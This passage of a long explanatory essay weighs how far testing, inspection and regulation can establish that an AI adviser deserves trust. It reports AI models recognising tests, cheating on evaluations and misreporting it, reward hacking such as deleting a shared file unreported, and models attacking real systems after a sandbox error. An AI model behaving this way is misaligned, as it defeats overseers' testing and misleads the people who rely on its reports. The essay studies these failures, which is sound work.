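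Now suppose that a bad adviser can usually recognise a test, and lapses only when it fails to. It fails to recognise one test in 1,000, and lapses in 1% of those. Its chance of lapsing in any given trial is therefore one in 100,000, and it passes all 1,000 trials with probability 0.99. The odds that the adviser is bad are now 1/9 × 0.99, or 0.11, which is a probability of 9.9%, so the manager has learned almost nothing. He would need about a million clean trials to become as confident as he was in the first case. If the adviser can also tell when work is real, it will lapse in 1% of real cases.

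The table adds two variations.

| Assumption about a bad adviser | Chance that it passes 1,000 trials | Probability of bad values afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| It lapses in 1% of trials | 0.004% | 5 in a million |
| It misses one test in 1,000 and lapses in 1% of those | 99% | 9.9% |
| It misses one test in 1,000 and lapses in all of those | 37% | 3.9% |
| It lapses in 1% of scenarios, and the tester runs 10 scenarios 100 times each | 90% | 9.1% |

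The last row shows why independence matters. If the adviser always does the same thing in the same scenario, running the scenario 100 times reveals no more than running it once, so the manager has only ten trials. The hospital's thousand invented plans count as a thousand trials only if they differ in ways that affect the adviser's behaviour.

In practice, nobody knows which kind of bad adviser to worry about. If the manager divides his 10% equally between the careless kind in the first row and the test-spotting kind in the second, 1,000 clean trials lower that to 5.2%. The trials nearly rule out a careless adviser, but not one that hides its faults, as O'Neill would expect from her point about dishonest professionals. The starting 10% is also a guess. If the test-spotting kind is the main worry, a colleague who started at 1% will still be at about 1% after the trials, so testing would not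 settle the colleague's disagreement with the manager.

### Recognising a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, September 2026) measured how close real systems are to the test-spotting adviser. The researchers showed 12 models 746 transcripts of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They then asked each model questions such as whether the conversation seemed to serve a real need or to assess the system. They scored the answers by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. A model that guessed would score 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1.

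The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones, and all three companies have since released newer models. Even so, a model that scored 0.89 could recognise 999 of every 1,000 tests only by also mistaking a lot of real work for tests, and it would then behave well with many real users too.

These scores are averages, and some tests are much easier to spot than others. The models were also answering a direct question, so Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The scores also depend on details that have little to do with a model's ability. In one set of scores, about 11% of the variation was explained by which system had produced the real-use transcripts, because every model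 judged transcripts from Anthropic's Claude models more lifelike than the rest.

A model can also recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 25 models in which only five showed a difference of more than 1 percent in how often they complied with requests when they believed they were being observed and when they did not. It also cites a finding that models' remarks about a test have little connection with what they do next. Li and colleagues, however, cite several experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with test awareness changed models' behaviour on safety tests.

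A model's written remarks are a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. Li and colleagues report that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on tests rose from 20% to 80% during its training, while models that don't reason in writing make such remarks less than 1% of the time but may still recognise tests. The evidence doesn't suggest that a typical current model is like the adviser in the table's second row. But newer models are better at recognising tests, so a developer can't assume that a clean result means what it would have meant if the model hadn't recognised the test.

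### Flattery and dishonesty

Researchers call it sycophancy when a medical adviser recommends whatever the doctor is likely to approve. A tester can look for it by describing the same patient twice and changing only the treatment the doctor says she prefers. A doctor's opinion is evidence about her patient, so it would be reasonable for the adviser to move somewhat towards her preference. The test therefore works better when the stated preference is clearly a mistake.

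Published figures on flattery are hard to interpret. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It lists a sycophancy rate of 17.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. This figure is useful for comparing models on the same test, but it doesn't show how often the model would flatter a hospital manager about his beds.

User complaints have a different weakness, because flattery is probably the fault that users are least likely to report. Someone whose bad idea an adviser has praised may not know there is anything to complain about. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. An automatic classifier labelled 328 of them (9.1%) as sycophancy and 1,566 (43.4%) as overeagerness. Nobody has verified the reports, and they come from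 websites that programmers use.

There is better evidence that AI systems give misleading accounts of their own conduct. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) came across the problem while measuring what models can do. Its July 2026 report, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, described cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Models searched the internet for existing solutions, attacked systems that were not part of the exercise, or probed the testing software for the answer. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the study, gives results for five models with 475 runs each. Attempts to cheat ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

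The researchers then asked the models whether they had cheated, and the models didn't always admit it. According to CyberScoop, when a user challenged them, fewer than half said that breaking the rules was wrong. AISI cautions that this doesn't imply a humanlike intention to deceive. The manager has a problem whether or not the adviser intended to deceive him, because he approved the bed plan based on the adviser's own summary.

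The same combination has turned up outside tests of ability. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and did something to conceal it or avoid detection. The catalogue shows that this happens, but it can't show how often, because its compilers went looking for such cases.

### How often agents cheat

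Gray Swan's tracker also measures reward hacking, which means satisfying whatever decides success without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces, and that Gray Swan repeats every variant five times. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to free space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

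Gray Swan has run this test on 20 models, and their rates of cheating differ enormously. Five of them are:

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A hospital choosing between these models would have good reason to avoid the last one. Cheating in most runs is hard to explain innocently, and a model that recognised the tests and adjusted its behaviour would presumably have cheated less. The low rates are harder to interpret, because a model that seldom cheats in tests may cheat more often elsewhere. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. This prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the model could still notice that a scenario looks like a test.

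Repeating each variant five times shows how consistent a model is in that scenario. It is much weaker evidence of how the model would behave in a 26th scenario, such as writing a winter rota, so the number of scenarios matters more here than the number of runs.

Tests of a single agent may also miss what happens when several work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on whether cheating spreads. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing that someone had accepted a teammate's cheat. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it then cheated.

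If the hospital runs six agents that read one another's work, their lapses aren't independent, because a lapse by one raises the chance of a lapse by the others. A clean record for each agent tested alone therefore doesn't show that the team would have one, so the hospital would have to test them together.

### A model that failed

A failed test is usually more informative than a passed one. An adviser that recognised a test and concealed its faults would pass, so one that fails either didn't recognise the test or didn't adjust its behaviour.

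OpenAI acted on results of this kind in September 2026. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, it was less honest with users than its predecessor about which actions it had and hadn't taken. She also said it was worse about pressing ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when doing so might be unsafe.

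Both faults directly affect whether a person's approval means anything. Testing revealed them before any customer relied on the model, which was otherwise an improvement.

If a company retrains a model until it passes a test, the training may have removed the fault or only taught the model not to show it in tests of that kind. The final pass is therefore weaker evidence than a pass at the first attempt. For the same reason, GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate on Gray Swan's private scenarios is better evidence about the model than the same rate on OpenAI's own tests would be.

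### Rare failures and rare conditions

Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal the most important fault. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional company's machine. The model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did because of a mistake in the set-up.

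The models behaved differently from one another once they were outside. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, acknowledged that the company was real, and attacked it anyway. An unreleased research model broke into a stranger's system but stopped when it recognised the name of a real business. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible, tried repeatedly to abandon it, and looked for other targets when it couldn't.

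Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases. Its assessment doesn't cover a separate British evaluation, which Stokel-Walker describes in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. In that evaluation, agents took unauthorised actions online.

When Anthropic first looked for such incidents, in July, it found three in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. If every run carried that risk, a model would get through 1,000 trials without an incident about 98% of the time. This looks like the second row of the first table, but it doesn't establish that these models have a tiny chance of misbehaving in every setting.

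That conclusion would be wrong. Anthropic later built simulated exercises that reproduced the unusual features of the incidents, including a task with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed exercise would produce. But they suggest that Mythos 5 had a high chance of misbehaving in a rare situation. Anthropic admits that its earlier tests included no cybersecurity exercise that combined mixed signs about whether it was real with a task that had no solution within the rules.

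Bayes' rule can accommodate this, but the simple version with a fixed 1% chance of a lapse can't. A hospital that tests its adviser on 1,000 plans for winters with enough nurses learns very little about what the adviser will do in a winter when no rota can satisfy every rule. The hospital might learn more from a few dozen trials under those conditions, but it is hard to know in advance which conditions to try.

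The results from the newer models are also ambiguous, because these models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. Test awareness can therefore make a model look worse than it is, if it does things in a simulation that it would never do outside one. Anthropic still finds the behaviour worrying, because Mythos 5 also said that it was in a simulation when it wasn't.

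Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained two versions of it, one of which practised on tasks designed to teach it to respect limits and accept failure. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation the company had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and their preference outweighed the faint warning from the tests, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out the practice was a mistake.

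### Looking at the reasoning and the internals

Besides observing behaviour, researchers can read the reasoning that many AI systems write out before they act. They can also examine a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. Anthropic used both methods to investigate the incidents.

The models' written reasoning misled the company at first. In July, it reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, as they had repeatedly written. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

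Researchers took the outputs Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly treated them that way in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence when it had no task to finish. Its answers to questions also depended on the audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read, and in 13% otherwise.

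A second method was to replay the run from a chosen point after changing one thing, which resembles the test that Jones's account suggests for the frightened employee. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, researchers made the signs that the target was real more obvious. Mythos 5 then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. It gave up its original route only when it received an explicit message that the system was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

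For Opus 4.7, by contrast, extra evidence that the company was real made no difference, but permission did. It acted against the company's system in about 69% of unaltered replays. This fell to about 23% when the system displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when an instruction from the operator prohibited it. These experiments are probably the best evidence in the assessment about the models' values, because they show which facts changed what a model did as well as what it wrote. They also show that a single run can be misleading. The research model that stopped when it recognised a real business looked conscientious, but it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point.

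The evidence from activations was weaker. One of Anthropic's tools turns activations into short passages of English. Mythos 5 explicitly described its surroundings as simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the tool produced a passage indicating that the surroundings were real, although nothing in the nearby text indicated this. The model may have represented the truth internally while writing something else. But the tool can invent things, and Anthropic calls the results only weakly suggestive and inconclusive on their own.

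The tool also produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that the model was in fact writing a justification, so the tool may only have been describing the text. For the research model, the tool found a steady signal of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target and then carried on, but no reliable signal in answers where the model agreed to stop. Ten answers are not many, and the company's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it would mean for a model to hold a belief at all.

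These investigations began after something had gone wrong, so the researchers knew which model to examine and roughly where in the run to look. The manager has a harder task, because she needs an inspection that would reveal an adviser's bad values before it acted on them. Anthropic's audits before release did not do this. Its researchers still trust a model's written reasoning and answers to questions more than the newer tools, mainly because they have more experience interpreting such text. Written reasoning also calls for some caution, since AISI did not find all of the models' cheating by reading it.

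Inspecting an adviser's activations can still change the manager's estimate of whether its values are good. A bad adviser that recognises tests may behave perfectly in all of them, but its activations might still differ from a good adviser's. If a tool could detect that difference reliably, a single inspection would be stronger evidence than thousands of clean trials. A tool that flags good and bad advisers equally often has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its result would not change the manager's estimate. Nobody has yet shown how reliable current tools are on advisers whose values are independently known to be bad, in the situations where it would matter.

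### Advice that anyone can check

An adviser's values matter much less when people can check its advice without relying on it. The clearest examples come from mathematics, where theorems and proofs can be written in a language called Lean, precisely enough for a computer to verify them. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a confident tone or a misleading summary has no effect on the result.

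Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions the November 2026 announcement of a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was made with Claude, but people can accept a proof that has passed Lean's check without judging Claude's aims. An adviser that wanted to deceive mathematicians could not do so in the steps, because a false step would fail the check.

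People still have to read the statement of the theorem, because Lean verifies exactly what the author wrote, and if a definition is slightly wrong, the theorem may not be the one mathematicians wanted. They also have to check that the proof doesn't rely on an unproved assumption. O'Neill's worry about descriptions therefore applies here too, but in a mild form. The statement is short compared with the proof, experts can read all of it, and once they have the right statement, nothing in the thousands of lines of proof can make it false.

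In Lean, a proof passes the check only if it is correct. Ordinary software already lacks this guarantee. A programmer can test an AI system's code, but the tests cover only some of the things the code might do, so an agent can pass them with code that doesn't work properly. A third of Vaid's agents cheated in the first round after learning that work which passed the visible tests would be accepted.

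The gap is very wide for the winter bed plan, because nobody can state precisely what makes a plan good. Whether it works depends partly on how many people catch influenza, which no proof can establish. It also depends on how much a shorter wait in the emergency department is worth compared with a safer night for a frail patient, and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about that. Some advice can be checked later, as when a hospital compares a risk score's predictions with what happened to its patients. This helps with the next decision, but only after someone has lived with the results of the first.

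A record of correct proofs is also weak evidence about an adviser's values. Lean accepts only valid proofs, whether the adviser's values are good or bad, so 1,000 valid proofs are about as likely from a good adviser as from a bad one, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The proofs show that the adviser is very capable, but they give the manager no reason to think it would mention the weekend rota.

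He can still use a program to check parts of the plan. A short program could reject any rota with fewer than four nurses on the ward for frail elderly patients at any hour, and it would have caught the table on page 94 whatever the adviser's values were. But someone would have had to think of that rule beforehand, and the plan passed the rule the manager did think of, which was about average staffing.

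## How well do people place trust in AI advice?

No program can check most of the winter bed plan, so the manager has to decide how far to rely on the adviser. O'Neill would want the manager's trust to depend on how good the adviser is. Researchers who study AI advice use a similar standard, called appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition of it as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. People can fail at this by accepting incorrect advice (over-reliance) or rejecting correct advice (under-reliance).

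How often people accept an AI system's advice is a poor measure of how well they place their trust in it. Suppose a decision has two options and the adviser picks the right one 75% of the time. A manager who accepts 60% of both its right and its wrong recommendations makes the correct decision 55% of the time (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4). If he starts accepting 80% of both, he is correct 65% of the time. His decisions have improved, but he is no better at spotting mistakes. With an adviser that was right only 40% of the time, the same change would lower his accuracy from 48% to 44%.

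### When people learn whether the advice was right

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested directly whether people rely more on advisers who give better advice. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI system that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, the adviser's answers were always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers measured how many participants switched to its answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

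In the first two experiments (123 and 128 American students), the fifth question was one the student had been unsure about. In the third (420 students), it was one the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how many students ended up with the adviser's answer after a conversation.

| Student's view of the fifth question | Adviser's first four answers | With feedback | Without feedback |
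|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | All right | 95% | 90% |
| Unsure | Half right | 80% | 88% |
| Unsure | All wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | All right | 67% | 38% |
| Confident and correct | All wrong | 21% | 48% |

When students got feedback, they relied less on an adviser that had been wrong. The adviser's record made no detectable difference without feedback (the gap between 38% and 48% may be due to chance). Even with feedback, 61% of the unsure students sided with an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

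Students who got no feedback did catch some errors. In the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them on the first four questions, they switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. But rejecting some false answers didn't make them warier on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. Students who rated themselves more knowledgeable about the subject were no harder to persuade, though those who liked effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

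The fourth experiment, with 386 adults recruited online, compared AI advisers with human ones. The first time an adviser disagreed with them, people switched to the AI's answer 83% of the time and to a human's 50%. So trust in the AI system started high, and people lost it only when they saw the system make mistakes. The human advisers were other participants, who often knew no more than the people they were advising, so this doesn't show that people would prefer an AI system to a doctor.

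The researchers didn't pay participants for correct answers, and all five conversations took place in one sitting. A manager with patients to protect might be more careful than a student doing a logic puzzle, but he would get much worse feedback. If more frail patients fall in January, the cause could be the weekend rota, an influenza outbreak or bad luck, and he will have approved several more plans by then.

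### Explanations, doubts and warnings

If feedback is slow or missing, an adviser might help people judge its advice by explaining it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with help from an AI system that combined a car's photographs with its specifications. Some participants saw only the system's combined conclusion, while others also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. Some people in each group also saw written explanations.

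The researchers chose the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed. Participants who could see that the assessments agreed followed the advice more often, including when it was wrong. Seeing that the assessments disagreed did not change how often they followed it. Explanations made people's decisions more accurate by leading people to follow the advice more, as in the arithmetic above.

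Taking agreement as a good sign is reasonable, since two assessments that agree are often more reliable, but the researchers had deliberately broken the link between agreement and reliability. People also ignored disagreement, which is more worrying because one would expect it to make them look more closely. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found AI assistance improved people's performance but explanations didn't improve it further.

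Some other methods look more promising. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people relied less on an AI system's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. That helps only if the system expresses more doubt when it is more likely to be wrong. Otherwise people will reject good advice along with bad. Other experiments tested methods that let people assess an answer instead of only deciding whether to believe the adviser. Sources helped people reject incorrect answers, and questions that prompted them to reason about an answer helped them notice flawed claims.

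According to the same review, designs that encourage deliberation can reduce over-reliance but still get worse ratings from users, so a developer who judges an adviser by its ratings has a reason to leave such designs out. People may also check less when they have access to AI. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study of medical questions in which people with access to AI checked facts significantly less and did worse.

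A general warning is not enough. Jones and colleagues told participants that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically. In the second experiment, 89% of students still sided with an adviser that had been wrong every time. The warning may have done some good, but there was no comparison group without it to test this.

### What makes an adviser seem credible

Attitude studies measure people's opinions of an adviser rather than their use of its advice. Unlike the trust polls that O'Neill criticises, these studies are usually about a particular adviser, but they still can't show whether that adviser deserves its rating.

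*AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment led by Penn State researchers. They offered 135 American adults an online therapy session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, and an AI assistant called CareBot gave a second opinion that either agreed or disagreed. Participants found the recommendation more credible when CareBot agreed. When it disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier. Both effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex humanlike.

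A patient has good reason to feel less certain when a competent second adviser disagrees with the first. She seems to have less reason to think her doctor is lazy, since Dr. Alex gave the same recommendation in both cases. The researchers measured participants' impressions after one short session, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would have refused the therapy.

Seeming human may also affect what kind of trust people feel. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users a page with a built-in AI assistant. They varied whether the assistant displayed one function or three, and whether it gave a short rationale for its output. Displaying three functions made people think the assistant could do more, but neither change reliably made it seem more intelligent.

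People who thought the assistant more humanlike also tended to think it more benevolent, meaning attentive to their interests. After controlling for how intelligent it seemed, the researchers found no reliable link between humanlike impressions and judgements of its ability or integrity. They didn't vary how human the assistant appeared, so they can't say which impression led to the other. If seeming human makes an adviser seem benevolent, a friendly manner could easily mislead its users.

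Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated agreement with an adviser's decision from agreement with its reasons. Their 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, first completed a questionnaire about their values. Each then read eight everyday dilemmas, with replies from three AI advisers. Take a parent who cares most about family and is wondering whether to accept a promotion:

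- One adviser says to keep the time with the children, because being there is how a parent cares for them.
- Another also says to keep the time, but because refusing now leaves the parent free for a bigger offer later.
- The last says to take the promotion, because the money will support the family.

Participants most often wanted to ask the adviser that shared their values but recommended the other option. They chose it 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the adviser that matched both their values and their decision and 29% for the one that matched only their decision. Perhaps they wanted to hear a case against their own view from an adviser with similar values.

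The preference faded when participants imagined giving the advisers new tasks, and they then didn't reliably favour any adviser. They also became warier as the adviser's role grew, choosing no adviser at all 12% of the time when they only had to consult it, 27% when it would draft a message for them and 38% when it would act for them.

The choices between advisers were hypothetical, so the experiment shows whom people would ask but not whose advice they would follow. The researchers also inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, and they may have been wrong about some participants. In any case, an adviser with bad values could appeal to a parent's love for her children as fluently as one with good values.

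Yun and Bickmore (2025), in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, surveyed 297 people about looking for health information online. Only 63 had used chatbots for it. Of these, 19.4% had cross-checked what the chatbot told them and 48.4% had followed its advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media, so people may often have ignored a chatbot they doubted instead of checking what it said. These early results rely on a small number of users' recollections, and they don't show whether the advice people followed was good.

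### Advisers that work against their users

In several experiments, researchers have given an AI adviser a hidden aim that conflicts with its user's interests. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to choose between one good option and three harmful ones in hypothetical financial or emotional situations. After talking to an adviser with a hidden harmful aim, people in the emotional situations moved to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases, compared with 12.8% after talking to a neutral adviser. The gap was about as wide for financial decisions. Teaching established psychological tricks to the adviser did not make it more effective at moving people to harmful options.

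In the emotional situations, 86.4% of people called the harmful adviser helpful, almost the same as the 87.1% who said so of the neutral one. A hospital that judged the two advisers by user satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer the neutral one. People can also follow an adviser they consider unreliable. The students in Jones and colleagues' first experiment gave the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most of them still accepted its last answer.

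Specific warnings can protect people from such an adviser. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 American adults sought advice from an AI system that was secretly steering them towards a harmful belief, such as that high-risk investments are generally a good idea. About half of them saw on-screen labels for the adviser's manipulative tactics and an explanation of its hidden motive. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the adviser's goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for the others. More than half of the participants used AI daily or almost daily, so Yun and Bickmore's picture may already be out of date, although the study sought people interested in asking AI for advice.

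This is a large effect, but the labels came from the adviser itself. The researchers had instructed it to choose a tactic before each reply, and the screen displayed its choice. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the conversation alone, they agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all. Every participant also had a manipulative adviser, so the experiment can't show whether similar warnings would put people off an honest one.

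Another weakness of automatic detectors is that they may recognise manipulative language but miss the conversations that change people's minds. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) collected 1,035 conversations between people and AI advisers whose hidden aims were harmful in some cases and benign in others, and applied several existing tests for manipulation. The results were almost unrelated to how far people's beliefs had moved. Only a general rating of persuasiveness did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.14.

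People who know that an adviser is unreliable may still not know why. Jones and colleagues asked participants how likely it was that the adviser had made honest errors, and how likely it was that someone had told it to mislead them. When the adviser was always wrong and participants had full feedback, they rated the two explanations about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7 on average. The cause matters because a manager can guard against an incompetent adviser by giving it easier work, but an adviser with bad values may do the easy work perfectly.

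None of these studies tested an adviser that gives excellent advice for months and misleads its user only when their interests conflict and the user can't check. The user's trust would show up in a study of attitudes, and it would count as appropriate in a study of reliance for as long as the advice was right. The third experiment by Jones and colleagues comes closest, because some of its advisers were right four times and then argued for a falsehood. Of the students who had received feedback, 67% gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 38% of those who had received none, though the researchers didn't set out to test that comparison. Feedback protected students from an adviser that was always wrong, but it apparently made them easier to mislead when the adviser had earned their trust first.

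## Which institutions could stand behind an AI adviser?

A patient can judge her surgeon by more than how her own operations have gone. He needs a licence, his profession has a code of conduct, and he is supposed to put her interests ahead of his own. She can sue him if he is careless, his colleagues can report him, and inspectors visit his hospital. These safeguards failed the patients of the surgeon Ian Paterson for years, but those patients would hardly have been safer without them.

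People who use AI advisers need such support at least as much, since a run of good advice can make them easier to mislead. In O'Neill's view, accountability should give professionals a reason to behave well and outsiders evidence about whom to trust. Researchers have studied these institutions less than the technology. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 43 papers on trustworthiness from two AI ethics conferences and found that the research often stressed technical precision at the expense of social and ethical questions.

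### Licences and codes

A surgeon must pass examinations to get a licence and can lose it for misconduct. In the United States, nobody has to pass an examination before selling a general-purpose AI adviser, although software sold to diagnose disease may need approval as a medical device.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will forbid a "large frontier developer" to operate its most advanced models in the state without filing a disclosure statement. A large frontier developer is a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a model using an enormous amount of computing power. The New York State Senate gives 1 January 2027 as the law's starting date. The filing is closer to a business registration than a professional licence, because it only has to list details such as the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. The hospital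 manager could learn nothing from it about how an adviser behaves.

A real licence for AI advisers would also go out of date quickly. A surgeon changes little in the year after qualifying, but a developer may replace the model behind an adviser within months, and the examiners would then have to test the new one. A model that recognised the examination might also behave better in it than it would in a hospital.

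Codes of conduct have a closer counterpart in California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must explain how the company assesses dangerous capabilities, when it uses outside evaluators and how it responds to serious incidents. A company that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

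Under this arrangement, each AI company writes its own framework and is fined for breaking it, as if each surgeon wrote his own rules. A cautious company that promises a lot can end up in more legal trouble than a careless one that promises little. But the arrangement has some value, because companies have to publish their frameworks, and rivals, journalists and customers can complain about lax ones.

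The bigger limitation is that the frameworks address catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. New York and Illinois use almost the same definition. A dozen falls over the winter caused by the weekend rota would be far below this threshold. An adviser could put the hospital's costs ahead of its patients for years without its developer breaking any of these rules.

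One provision does come close to addressing an AI system's values. Developers must report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The provision covers only deception of the developer, so a model that misled a hospital manager about his nurses would not trigger it.

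### What a user can read

The three state laws are very similar. The version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) that the state senate passed adds an annual audit to what California and New York require.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| What developers publish | Safety framework and a report on each new model | The same | The same, plus an audit summary and a redacted audit report |
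| Time allowed to report a serious incident to the state | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| First yearly public summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The manager could make some use of the report on each new model. It must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, so he could check whether the developer advises against using the model to plan staffing. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. The laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about these risks, which gives him more reason to believe the report than an advertisement. But developers can defend a false statement by showing that they made it reasonably and in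 good faith. Nothing the report must contain would show him how often the model leaves awkward facts out of a summary.

The manager would learn even less about incidents. The reports that companies send to the state are exempt from public records laws, and the yearly summaries combine them and remove the names, so he couldn't tell which companies had incidents. There are good reasons for this secrecy. A detailed account of how a model evaded its developer's controls could help someone do it again, and companies may report more frankly if officials keep the reports confidential. So the incident reports may improve companies' conduct without helping the manager choose between them. O'Neill, in *Trust, Trustworthiness and Audit*, warned against dealing with that gap through "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters".

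The manager's one way to act is to report a serious incident, which the states must let members of the public do as well as developers. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's, and nothing that has happened on his ward would count as a serious incident under the law.

If it applied, European law would give hospital managers more practical help in their daily work. The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems to give the organisations using them instructions that describe the systems' accuracy and limitations. Suppliers must also design the systems so that people can oversee them properly, and make those people aware that they may come to rely on the systems too much.

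An amendment to the Act has postponed these duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, and the National Law Review describes it as the first substantive change to the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A general-purpose adviser that a manager uses for a winter bed plan may not count as high-risk.

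### Auditing the developer

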